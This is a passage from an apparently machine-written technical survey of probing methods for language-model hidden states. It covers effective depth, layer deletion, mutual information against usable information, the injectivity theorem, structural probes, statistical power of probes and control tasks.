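The researchers then investigated why real layers are more alike than the reference predicts. They recalculated the reference using each model's actual update sizes and starting state, and all sixteen models were still 17% to 77% below it. When they also included the measured similarity between updates, every model was 3% to 89% above the new reference. The correlation between different layers' updates therefore more than accounts for the gap. One would expect this correlation if layers keep renewing the same information, but the measurement doesn't show what the updates have in common.

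Models with random weights also have low effective depth. Gahtan and colleagues divide effective depth by the number of layers, and on that scale trained and random versions of a model differ by at most 0.018. This division makes the difference look smaller than it is. Without the division, training lowers effective depth from about 1.5 to 1.1 in Qwen3.5 2B and raises it from about 1.1 to 1.5 in Llama 3.1 8B. The architecture keeps effective depth close to 1 in both random and trained models, but training changes how alike the layers are, in a direction that varies by model.

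To test whether carrying the state forward causes the similarity, the researchers trained small twelve-layer models that multiplied the existing state by a factor γ before each of a layer's two additions. With γ at 0.5 or 0.25, effective depth rose, but the models learned only how often each character occurs. With γ at 0.75, the models trained normally and effective depth hardly changed. It was 9.2% of the number of layers, compared with 9.4% when γ was 1.

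The result for 0.75 is surprising if direct carrying is the main cause. Each layer multiplies the old state by 0.75 twice, so only about 6% of an early contribution remains after five layers. Yet the layers stayed just as similar, which suggests that later updates added much of the same content again. The experiment gives only limited support to direct carrying, both because of this result and because the models in which effective depth rose had also failed to learn.

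Gahtan and colleagues warn that a low effective depth does not mean a model leaves most of its layers unused, and their deletion tests support this. They removed layers from eight models, starting with those that changed the direction of the hidden state least, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Among the numbers of layers they tried removing, two was the most any model could lose without perplexity rising by more than 10%. This includes Qwen3.5 27B, which has 64 layers and an effective depth of 1.34. Removing two layers from Llama 3.1 8B raised perplexity from 4.6 to 5.8, and removing eight raised it to 56.1.

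### Skipping, deleting and swapping layers

Researchers can measure what a layer's update contributes by intervening on the layer. An early study of this kind, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024), deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy, except when the first layer was deleted or moved, which ruined the predictions. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting, so the order of some operations seems to matter less than whether they happen.

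Lad and colleagues suspect that transformers are robust to losing a layer because each layer adds its output to its input. Information can then reach the model's output by many routes, including short ones that bypass most layers, so removing a layer removes only some of them.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. The size of updates relative to the residual stream was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and grew again in the last few layers. The cosine between an update and the existing state was mostly negative in the later part of the first half, which the researchers interpret as erasing, and positive in the second half, which they interpret as strengthening what is already there.

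A negative cosine is weak evidence that a layer is erasing a particular property. The cosine depends mostly on the largest components of the state, so it can be negative when a layer shrinks those but leaves unchanged a small component that encodes a property such as part of speech. Csordás and colleagues caution that features may overlap in the same directions, and that the cosine can miss new features when a layer also strengthens or erases old ones.

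They also skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers above it, but those late layers mattered as much as others for the predicted next token. When they skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens, most layers in the second half made almost no difference. These layers seem to refine the prediction for the current token largely independently of one another.

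In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) use this approach to measure the "effective depth" of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Effective depth is the layer at which a model changes from building up information to refining its prediction. They locate it in three ways. The first is to find where the average cosine between update and state turns from negative to positive. The other two use the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate state to get an early prediction. One is to find the layer where the difference between this prediction and the final one drops below half its maximum, and the other is to find the layer where the top five tokens of the two predictions overlap by more than 0.3.

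The same term can therefore give very different numbers for models with the same number of layers:

| Study | Model with 64 layers | What effective depth measures | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gahtan and colleagues | Qwen3.5 27B | how distinct the layers' states are overall | 1.34 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | layer where updates begin to strengthen the state | 46 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | layer where the early prediction is halfway to the final one | 57 |
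| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | layer where the top five tokens begin to overlap | 59 |

The last three values come from the same model and the same mathematics problems, yet they range from 73% to 94% of the way through the network. Hu and colleagues conclude that the relative position of the change is stable across model sizes, but by the cosine criterion it ranges from 43% to 73% among the four base models on these problems. They acknowledge that their logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable. By the halfway criterion, the change occurs at layer 1 in one 1.5B model trained to reason at length, but at layer 22 in the base model it came from.

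Most of these studies examined decoders, not encoders such as BERT. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on models of protein sequences, several of which are trained as BERT is. Skipping late layers usually had little effect on the computations that followed, and the layers with little effect also had similar states. In ESM3, the early layers had the weakest effects instead. The results suggest that the link between similarity and weak influence isn't limited to decoders, although protein models can't show where linguistic information lies.

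### From similar layers to redundant linguistic information

If two layers have similar hidden states, a property that a probe can read from one is likely to be readable from the other. *Skip-It?* gives conditions under which this must hold. The first is that, with hidden states scaled to length 1, the average cosine distance between the two layers (1 minus their cosine similarity) is below ε/2. The second is that the best prediction of the property from both states together changes by at most α per unit of change in one state and β per unit of change in the other. If both conditions hold, the mean squared difference between the best predictions from each layer alone is less than 2(α² + β²)ε.

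The guarantee is strong only if α and β are small, but they are large for a property encoded by a small component of the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state of length 1 contains no information about a label of ±1. The next layer adds a component of length 0.1 along an unused direction, pointing one way for +1 and the opposite way for −1. The cosine similarity between the old and new states is 0.995, but a probe's accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. This is consistent with the theorem because the best prediction must change from −1 to +1 over a distance of 0.2, so α is about 10 and the limit is about 2, above the actual squared difference of 1. A small update can therefore add a property that a probe could not read from any earlier layer.

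A probe can also read a property easily when that property makes up too little of the state to affect CKA much. Suppose the noise in the earlier example is equally strong in all 768 directions of a BERT-sized state. After one layer, the label accounts for about 1% of the variance, yet a probe reads it with 99.9% accuracy. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found a real case in a speech model tuned to identify speakers. Probes could read phonetic information from the top layers with some success, although that information contributed almost nothing to reconstructing those layers' states.

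Gahtan and colleagues averaged over whole passages, which is even further from what most linguistic probes do. Averaging mixes nouns with verbs and subjects with objects, so their scores can be used to compare what the layers contain about a passage, but not to show that a particular word's part of speech or grammatical role is equally readable at every layer.

Deletion tests don't measure how much linguistic information a layer's hidden state contains, which can be a great deal even when the layer is dispensable. Deleting layer l removes only its update fₗ, but a probe at that layer reads hₗ, which also contains everything that earlier layers added and no layer has since cancelled. Lad and colleagues, drawing on earlier probing studies, describe a stage in the first half of the network where probe accuracy rises considerably but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token.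 The middle layers in that stage were robust to deletion, so such robustness doesn't show that probe accuracy has stopped rising at that depth.

Finding the same property at many layers also does not show how it got there. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes features that appear in most layers of a model and whose directions change gradually from one layer to the next. Several layers may have formed such a feature together, or an early layer may have formed it and later layers amplified it. Training a separate probe at each layer could give the same accuracy curve in both cases, because each probe is fitted to the property's direction at its own layer.

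## Information that is present and information a probe can extract

A probe's accuracy depends on both the hidden state and the probe. Mutual information, which does not depend on the probe, is how much knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about a label, no matter how hard the label is to decode. Pimentel and colleagues argue that probing should aim to estimate this quantity. If so, researchers should prefer whichever probe performs best, however complex it is. Under one further assumption, nearly all layers that use context contain the same information about a label.

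### How a probe's score bounds mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a label T takes the value t with probability p(t), its entropy in bits is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

If half of all words are nouns and half are verbs, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. If 90% are nouns, guessing is easier and the entropy is 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the hidden state R. Mutual information is the difference:

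I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, because it depends on the true probability p(t | r) of each label given each hidden state. A probe supplies an approximation, q(t | r). Its cross-entropy, H_q(T | R), is the average of −log₂ q(t | r) over labelled examples, which is also what training normally minimises. Since −log₂ q equals −log₂ p + log₂(p/q), averaging gives

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + average of log₂(p/q)

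The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. It is zero if they agree and positive otherwise, so the cross-entropy can't be lower than the true conditional entropy. Therefore

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

If a hidden state determines whether a word is a noun or a verb, and both are equally common, the mutual information between the state and the label is 1 bit. A probe that always assigns the correct label a probability of 0.8 has a cross-entropy of 0.32 bits, so it gives a lower bound of only 0.68 bits on the mutual information, even though its accuracy is 100%. Assigning a probability of 0.99 instead raises the bound to 0.99 bits. If a probe often assigns a high probability to the wrong label, its cross-entropy can exceed 1 bit, which makes the bound negative and uninformative.

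The best-performing probe therefore gives the tightest bound on mutual information. Many researchers prefer simple probes because a complex one might learn the task itself, and some choose probes by selectivity for the same reason. Pimentel and colleagues reply that mutual information does not distinguish learning the task from finding the information, since a probe can predict new labels from a hidden state only if the state is informative about them. This is correct, but it means mutual information also includes whatever a probe can predict by identifying the word and assigning its usual label.

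### Why BERT cannot add information to a sentence

The data-processing inequality states that no calculation on R can increase its mutual information with T. For any function c,

I(T; c(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

BERT's hidden states are a function of the sentence S, so they can't contain more information about a label than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues then assume that every token in every context has a unique hidden state. The states then determine the sentence, so an inverse function BERT⁻¹ exists, and applying the inequality twice gives

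I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. Under the same assumption, the state of a single token is enough to identify the whole sentence.

Pimentel and colleagues support the assumption by noting that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to have exactly the same vector. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, because a trained network's hidden states are not drawn at random.

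The result implies that, with perfect probes, the difference between BERT's score and that of a word-type control would equal the information that the rest of the sentence adds to the word. This quantity is a property of the language, so it would be the same for every model that satisfies the assumption, which is awkward for probing.

### Part of speech and dependency labels in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless estimated these quantities for multilingual BERT. For each estimate they trained 50 feed-forward probes with randomly chosen settings, including the number of layers, and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. They compared BERT with two controls that ignore context. One used fastText static word embeddings, trained separately for each language. The other, the one-hot control, gave each word type an arbitrary vector and adjusted it while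 training the probe.

The table shows part-of-speech results for seven of the eleven languages, in bits. Lower numbers mean the probe was less uncertain about the tag.

| Language | Entropy of tags | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | Left with one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Urdu | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
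| Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 |

On part-of-speech tags, BERT beat fastText in only five languages: the first four in the table and Marathi. Its largest advantage was 8.8% of the tags' entropy, in Korean. On dependency labels, BERT beat fastText in all eleven languages, but its advantage was below 5% in five of them and peaked at 12% in English. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part-of-speech tagging is not a very informative probing task.

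The percentages make BERT's advantage look small because they are shares of the label's total entropy, and fastText had already removed most of that entropy. For English dependency labels, fastText left 1.00 bit of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText left.

When BERT does worse than fastText, the gap can't be a real difference in mutual information. If BERT's state identifies the word, it contains at least as much information about the tag as any static vector for that word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these results to the difficulty of training a probe on limited data.

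The two controls show how large this effect can be. If every word has its own vector, fastText and one-hot vectors both identify the word exactly, so they have the same mutual information with the tag. Yet in Tamil the one-hot control left 1.57 bits of uncertainty about the tag, while fastText left 0.47. The Tamil training set had only 6,329 words. A one-hot vector doesn't help a probe with a word missing from that set, whereas fastText gives similar words similar vectors. The 1.10-bit difference therefore reflects how easily a probe can learn from each kind of vector.

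### The injectivity theorem

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the uniqueness assumption for decoders. They showed that, with probability one, a decoder-only transformer produces a different final hidden state at the last token for every prompt up to a fixed maximum length.

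The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′. Let θ stand for all of the model's weights and r for the last token's final hidden state, and define

g(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide (have the same hidden state) exactly when g(θ) = 0. Every step in the model is real-analytic, meaning a power series describes it around every point, so g is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which takes up no volume. The sine function, for example, is zero only at isolated points. ReLU is zero for all negative numbers but not for positive ones, so it isn't analytic, and the proof doesn't cover models that use it.

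To show that g is not zero everywhere, we need only one choice of weights with g(θ) above zero. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, we can choose weights that switch off all the layers, leaving only the token and position embeddings, which differ. If the prompts differ only earlier, we can choose weights that make one attention head attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy that token's information to the last position. The set of weights that make this pair collide therefore has measure zero. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the set of weights that make at least one pair collide also has measure zero, and random initial weights drawn from, say, a normal distribution have probability zero of being in it.

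Training by gradient descent keeps the probability of a collision at zero after any finite number of steps. Each step, with learning rate η and loss L, changes θ to θ − η∇L(θ). Except on a set of measure zero, this change is locally reversible, so it can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none.

The theorem assumes ordinary or stochastic gradient descent with learning rates between 0 and 1. Nikolaou and colleagues found that all 18 recent models they checked, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, use analytic activation functions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the argument to each layer separately and to smooth optimisers such as Adam. The extension doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, which are common, so for many trained models the evidence has to come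 from tests.

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other text, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about five billion in all. They counted two states as a collision if the distance between them was below 0.000001, and found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at layer 1 and 0.620 at the last layer. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states. This gave 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B, again with no collisions.

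The SIPIT algorithm recovers prompts from hidden states. It needs the states of all positions at one layer, and it works from left to right, trying possible tokens until one reproduces the observed state. It recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, in an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens, while trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. Recovering a prompt efficiently from the last token's state alone remained a problem for future work.

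### What the theorem leaves out

BERT is an encoder, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and the uniqueness of its hidden states remains an assumption. In a decoder, a hidden state identifies only the text up to its own token. The bare embedding contains no context. If each word is one token, "blind" is the third word in both "love is blind" and "greed can blind", so its embedding is the same in both, whatever the weights are.

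Two states can also differ by too little to be told apart in practice. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, two sequences that differ only in how often they repeat the last token have final states that become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. At some length, the difference becomes too small for a computer's number format to represent. The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B similarly came from near-identical pieces of code with different numbers of line breaks at the end.

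Rounding a model's weights has a different effect from rounding its hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding models' weights to 4 bits. Von Strauss rounded the hidden states instead and found no collisions at 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The results are compatible, because rounding the weights gives a slightly different model whose states can still take many values, while rounding the states can make nearby states identical.

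Within these limits, contextual layers are almost guaranteed to carry the same information. If the last token's state identifies the prompt at every layer, then its mutual information with a label always equals the prompt's. Mutual information rises once, when the first attention step brings in context, and stays constant through the later layers. A decoder with random weights has the same values, since the theorem also holds before training. Mutual information therefore can't show at which contextual layer a property arises, or whether the model has learned anything about it.

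### Usable information

Information can be present but very hard to extract. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered most short texts from GPT-2's last-layer states, but they had to run a long numerical search for every token. Neither a part-of-speech probe nor the model's next layer performs a comparable search.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information to take the decoder into account. A researcher first chooses a family V of allowed decoders, such as all linear probes. H_V(T | R) is the lowest cross-entropy that any decoder in V can reach when it sees the hidden state, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without it. Usable information, or V-information, is

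I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If the family V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions, usable information is proportional to the variance they explain. For ordinary classifier probes, H_V(T) equals H(T), so usable information is the best lower bound on mutual information that probes in V can give.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic, because a reader with unlimited computation could decrypt the message. For any reader with realistic computing power, only the plain text contains usable information about the topic.

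A small grammatical example shows how a layer can do the equivalent of decryption. Suppose a hidden state contains two bits, a and b. Bit a is 1 if the subject is plural, and bit b is 1 if the verb is plural. The label is 1 if the subject and verb disagree in number, so it is the exclusive or (XOR) of a and b. All four combinations of a and b are equally common.

| a | b | Label | Product ab | 2a + 2b − 4ab − 1 |
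|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The label has 1 bit of entropy, and a and b together determine it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Logistic regression, a linear probe for two classes, calculates a score w₁a + w₂b + c and turns it into a probability. The average score is (w₁ + w₂)/2 + c for both the two rows with label 1 and the two rows with label 0. Because the loss is convex, giving every row that average score can't increase the cross-entropy. With one score for all rows and equally common labels, the best probability is one half and the cross-entropy is 1 bit, so the probe extracts no usable information.

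Now suppose the next layer adds the product ab to the hidden state. A feed-forward network can do this with one hidden unit, since ReLU(a + b − 1) equals ab for these inputs. The last column of the table is a linear function of a, b and ab, and its sign gives the correct label in every row. If the probe uses 5 times that column as its score, its cross-entropy is 0.01 bits, so it extracts 0.99 bits. With larger multipliers, the extracted information approaches 1 bit. Mutual information stays at 1 bit through the layer, while usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit.

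The choice of score matters even here. A linear boundary on a and b alone can classify three of the four rows correctly, for instance by predicting disagreement whenever a + b is above 0.5. A linear probe could therefore reach 75% accuracy on a label about which logistic regression extracts no information.

Processing can thus increase usable information, although it can't increase mutual information, by the data-processing inequality. It can also reduce usable information. If the states of Llama 3.1 8B are injective, the fall in lexeme scores that Li and Subramani found in that model means only that the information became harder to extract with a linear probe, not that it disappeared.

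Limited data can have a similar effect to a limited decoder. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines information relative to an agent that learns from a finite number of examples, and proves that the data-processing inequality can fail under this definition too. In its counterexample, the agent predicts a label from a count, but the relation between them depends on the count's mean, which the agent doesn't know. Subtracting the mean from the count improves the agent's predictions and removes nothing it could use.

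Usable information gives a reason to study simple probes even when memorisation isn't a concern. Pimentel and colleagues themselves suggest that future work should measure ease of extraction, and they note an earlier argument that simple probes may show whether later parts of a model could easily use the information. The drawback is that every result depends on the chosen family of probes, and that choice needs its own justification. Selectivity and description length account for the effort of extraction in other ways, and conditional probing measures how much usable information a layer adds to a baseline.

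### Failure with one family of probes

When a probe performs no better than its baseline, the result applies only to that family of probes, that amount of data and that layer. Research on sentence structure shows how much the result can depend on the probe family.

The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, looks for a matrix B that makes the distance between two words' hidden states match their distance in the sentence's dependency tree:

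d(hᵢ, hⱼ) = ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖

The distance between two words in the tree is the number of grammatical links on the path between them. The matrix makes the probe linear, but the model need not store sentence structure in a form that a linear probe can extract.

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced this distance with one based on a radial basis function:

d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

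The new nonlinear probe trains the same matrix as the linear one, so it has no more trainable parameters. On the last layer of multilingual BERT, it recovered more of the links between words than the linear probe in all six languages tested, when trained with regularisation. The smallest gain was in Basque, from 58.4% to 61.0% of links, and the largest was in Tamil, from 48.5% to 57.0%.

Nonlinearity alone doesn't explain the improvement. A polynomial version of the probe did better than the linear one only in English and Tamil, and a sigmoid version did worse in all six languages. White and colleagues point out that the radial basis function resembles the formula for attention weights, which also uses an exponential to score how well two vectors match. They suggest that BERT stores syntactic information in a form that attention can use.

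The nonlinear probe also didn't do best on every measure. It was the best at ranking all the distances in a sentence only in Basque and Turkish. Its distances have a fixed upper limit, but distances in a tree don't, so it is better at separating directly linked words from the rest than at distinguishing words that are far apart from words that are very far apart.

The structural probe also can't show which of two linked words depends on the other, because it measures only distance, which is the same in both directions. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) describes a polar probe that also uses the angle between words' transformed states to represent the type and direction of a link. The study reports AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing. For link types, the AUC was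 95% with the polar probe, 74% with the structural probe and 80% with no trained probe. The structural probe apparently discarded some information about link types that was available in the original states. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the polar probe as keeping a linearly readable code based on distance, so its better result doesn't imply that the model stores link types nonlinearly.

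More flexible probes often bring no benefit. Li and Subramani compared the selectivity of linear probes with that of probes with a hidden layer. In English, the linear probe was usually about as selective or more selective, for both inflection and lexeme. In Turkish, the probe with a hidden layer was more selective in several model families, especially for lexemes.

The same inconsistency appears outside linguistics. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used hidden states to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly before it began its answer. For GPT-OSS-20B at a high reasoning level, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.64 and a probe with a hidden layer reached 0.76. But when the task was to predict the proportion of correct answers, the probe with a hidden layer lost more performance at high reasoning levels than the linear probe.

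### Failure with too little data

Even a suitable probe can miss a signal if it is trained on too few examples. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the error in an estimate of usable information. For typical families of probes, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. More flexible families have a larger bound for the same N.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, calculated when a linear probe has enough statistical power to detect a signal. Their subject is information about gender, race, religion and age, but the calculation applies to any label that fits their assumptions. A fraction α of the texts contain evidence of the label, and the rest contain none. The hidden states of the informative texts form two bell-shaped clusters, one for each label, whose centres are a distance s apart relative to their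 spread. The uninformative texts form a third cluster halfway between them. The highest possible AUC is then

AUC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ(x) is again the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The three terms cover pairs of texts in which both, one or neither are informative. Even with perfectly separated clusters, the AUC can't exceed 0.755 if only 30% of the texts are informative. Under these assumptions the limit applies to nonlinear probes as well, unlike in the XOR example, where a nonlinear probe would solve the problem.

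For a weak signal, the number of test examples needed to detect it is approximately

n = (2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (sα))²

Here z₁ depends on the acceptable rate of false positives and z₂ on the desired chance of detecting a real signal. For a false-positive rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ is 1.64 and z₂ is 0.84. If s is 1 and a tenth of the texts are informative, the test needs about 2,600 examples. With only 100 examples, about half of the texts would have to be informative.

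These figures assume the best possible probe. In simulations, trained probes needed a fraction α about 2 to 2.5 times as large as the formula predicts, equivalent to roughly four to six times as many examples. Hai and Li conclude that a study below the threshold should report that it was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased.

The tests covered six models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 7B. When every sentence contained an explicit marker, such as "man" or "woman", the AUC was 1.000 for all four attributes in all six models. When only 30% of 300 sentences contained one, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73. The models were the same in both cases, so the lower scores don't measure how clearly they distinguish the markers. A grammatical property that appears in few test sentences could produce a similarly weak result, although real grammatical categories may not form the kind of clusters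 the calculation assumes.

Repeating an analysis on the same data doesn't solve the problem. Hai and Li ran their procedure on pure noise and treated five rounds of cross-validation as independent samples. The false positive rate was 22% to 37% instead of the intended 5%.

*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) recommends that researchers estimate the sample size they need before they build a dataset. They first compare two probing set-ups in a small pilot study. They then take half the difference in performance as the target margin of error and use a generalisation bound to calculate how much training data would achieve it. If the pilot shows almost no difference, the comparison may not be meaningful.

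### Failure at one layer

In the XOR example, the same logistic regression fails before the product is added and succeeds afterwards, so a probe that fails at one layer may succeed at the next. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. Their definition also requires researchers to specify how they measure error and how much they will accept.

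A probe's result also depends on how the label is encoded. Lee and colleagues cite studies that found the days of the week arranged in a circle in the hidden states of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A linear classifier with a separate output for each day can distinguish seven points on a circle. A linear regression that predicts the day's number from 1 to 7 can't fit them all, because day 7 is next to day 1. These two linear probes would give different results for the same layer.

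Some null results occur because the architecture guarantees that the information is missing. In a decoder, the state at a word cannot contain information that only later words determine. If the preceding text determines the label and the model's states are injective, the information is present at every contextual layer. A failed probe then shows only that this probe, with this much data, could not extract the information at that layer.

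## Whether the probe reads the representation or learns the task

A probe is trained on correct labels, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned from them more than what the language model computed. Even if the hidden states encoded only the identity of the current word, a probe trained on enough labelled text could tag most words correctly at every layer.

### Networks with random weights

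One way to test for this is to probe an untrained network. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained LSTMs on four tasks, including language modelling and translation, and left one LSTM at its random starting weights. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a state forward. They then trained probes with 1,000 hidden units to predict parts of speech and CCG supertags from each network's states.

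With all of the labelled data, about 50,000 sentences, the random network was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained network on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. With 1% of the sentences, it fell below every trained network and even below a baseline that gives each word its most common tag. With the same reduction, the best trained network dropped only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags.

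In a random network, the state at each word still depends on that word and its neighbours, in a scrambled form. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with enough examples could recover the neighbouring words and memorise which tags go with which combinations. To check, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a single hidden state, out of about 1,000 fairly common words. Probes on the random network did better than those on any trained network, so the trained networks' advantage on tags can't come from preserving the neighbouring words better.

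A small gap between trained and random networks is weak evidence that training added little, because the size of the gap depends heavily on how many labels the probe is trained on.

### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomised the labels instead of the network. Their control task for part of speech works as follows:

1. List every word type in the corpus.
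2. For each type, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
3. Give every occurrence of the type that tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states with the new labels, and test it on new sentences.

If "blind" is randomly assigned the tag for plural nouns, it keeps that tag in both "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". No rule connects one word's tag to another's, so the probe has to identify each word and reproduce the tag it had in training. For a word that was not in the training data, it can only guess.

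The dependency task is to find the word that each word depends on. In its control version, each word type is randomly assigned one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the linguistic task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers on top of word vectors that it computes from spelling. ELMo is a recurrent network, not a transformer, so the figures may not carry over to BERT or GPT. These are the results for its first layer, in percent:

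| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Dependency edges | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (bilinear for edges) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| One hidden layer, constrained | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

The bilinear probe scores each pair of words with a single matrix. (The paper's text gives its selectivity as 16.7, but the paper's table lists that figure for a version trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs during training.)

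In part-of-speech tagging, adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 21.6 points, so almost all the extra capacity went into memorising. A linear map from ELMo's 1,024 numbers to 45 tags has about 46,000 weights, while a probe with 1,000 hidden units has over a million. Reducing the hidden units to ten lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points and raised selectivity to 16.6. Applying dropout to the larger probe, then the most popular way to restrain one, slightly lowered its selectivity, to 4.1.

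Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of ten linear probes with those of ten probes that had a hidden layer. The hidden layer helped most in telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment". But the probes with a hidden layer more often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the annotators had marked it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe detects a plural ending and a proper noun separately, then combines them. If so, the probe is adding a step that the network may never perform.

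Selectivity doesn't show how much of a probe's score comes from grammar and how much from memorisation. A control accuracy of 92.8% shows that a probe can memorise labels for most words, but not that it did so when it learned the real tags. For many words, the probe would give the same tag whether it relied on memory or grammar.

### Accuracy and selectivity rank the layers differently

In earlier studies, probes predicted part of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but selectivity is higher on the second layer. The table gives results for linear probes, with the control accuracies calculated by subtraction.

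| Hidden states | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Hewitt and Liang propose that probes use word identity to predict part of speech, and that word identity is easier to extract from layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors. If so, layer 1's lead of 0.6 points might have nothing to do with grammar. Selectivity also separates layer 2 from the random network, whereas their accuracies are nearly the same. When the probe had a hidden layer, the random network was slightly more accurate than layer 2, at 97.1% against 97.0%.

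However, layer 2's advantage in selectivity comes entirely from the control task, where accuracy fell by 6.0 points between the layers. A layer can gain selectivity just by making words harder to identify, even if part of speech is no easier to read. The reversal is a good reason not to trust a 0.6-point lead in accuracy, but it doesn't show that layer 2 represents part of speech better.

The reversal also depends on the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's results for dependency edges, the bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. Only the probe with a hidden layer was more selective on layer 2, at 1.4 compared with −1.0 on layer 1. Hewitt and Liang nevertheless write that layer 2 was more selective with every probe.

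### Description length

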